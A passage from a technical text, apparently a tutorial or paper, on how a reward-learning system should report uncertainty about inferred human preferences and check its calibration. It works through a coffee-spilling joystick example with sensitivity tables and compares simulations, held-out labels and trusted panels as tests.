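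Ordinary labels record a slight preference and an overwhelming one as the same choice. To improve calibration, Hahami and colleagues suggest also collecting people's confidence and training with the Brier score. This would give the learner better information about how strong preferences are, but it would not correct a misreading that people share.

### What the learner should report

A single probability for each reward leaves out most of what a reader needs. Take the person who spilled 75% of the coffee five times, with three candidate rewards, three equally likely regimes and β at 5. The constrained person can spill only 75% or 100%. Overall, "three-quarters" has a probability of 56% and "upright" has 44%, but the posterior within each regime is much more informative:

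| Regime | Probability of the regime | "Upright" | "Three-quarters" | "Spill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 12% | Under 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Constrained | 88% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Reward-independent | 0.1% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The report should list "upright" and "three-quarters" as rewards that more joystick demonstrations can't distinguish if the person is constrained. It should also include a question that could distinguish them, such as asking the person to compare two recordings. If there are too many rewards to list, the learner can describe the feasible set and give examples of rewards in it that would lead to different actions.

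This table shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions. It gives the overall probability of each reward after changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | "Upright" | "Three-quarters" | "Spill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 44% | 56% | 0.2% |
| β is 1 | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| β is 10 | 37% | 63% | Under 0.1% |
| The constrained person can spill only 50% or 75% | 0.1% | 56% | 44% |

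Changing β makes a moderate difference, but changing the constraint swaps "upright" and "spill". Under the original assumptions, the probability that the person prefers a 75% spill to an empty cup is 99.8%, since this preference holds under both of the likely rewards. Under the other constraint, the probability is only 56%. A report should therefore state that if the joystick allows only 75% or 100%, the person almost certainly doesn't want the whole cup spilled. It should also state whether someone tested the controls to find the joystick's limits or guessed them after seeing the spills.

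The ranges in such a table cover only the assumptions that someone thought to try, so they aren't confidence intervals. A designer could make them look narrow by trying only similar assumptions.

### Checking calibration when nobody can see the reward

Researchers should also report how they checked the probabilities. They know the true reward only for simulated people, so simulations allow a direct test of whether the probabilities assigned to rewards are calibrated. The test is demanding only if some simulated people violate the learner's assumptions.

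Suppose half of the simulated people are free and half can spill only 75% or 100%. In each group, equal numbers want the cup upright and want a spill. A learner that assumes everyone is free assigns a 92.4% probability that a person who spills 75% wants a spill, but only 35% of the simulated people who spill 75% want one. If the researcher had simulated only free people, the same learner would have looked perfectly calibrated. A good result shows that the method can handle the mistakes included in the simulation, but not how common those mistakes are among real people.

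Held-out labels come from real people and are easy to obtain, since the researcher only has to set some aside before training. Testing on them can reveal that a model has memorised its training data or exaggerates how predictable people are, but it can't reveal an annotator habit that affects both the training and held-out labels. Holding out whole groups of annotators, or labels collected under different conditions, makes the test stronger, because a habit confined to one group or one set of conditions would then show up as an error.

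Judgments from a trusted panel come closer to testing calibration on the reward. If the panel's sincere preferences match the 40% in the length example, 100 panel labels would give a standard error of about 5 points, enough to show that the learner's 58% is too high. With 25 labels, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the result would be unclear.

Checking a whole range of predictions takes far more labels. With ten bins of 100 panel labels each, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 0.04 by chance, so 1,000 trusted labels would be enough to detect only fairly large errors. A panel can also judge only what it can see and understand. If neither the panel nor the annotators can tell from a log that an installation failed, the learner can match the panel's judgments perfectly and still be wrong about the reward.
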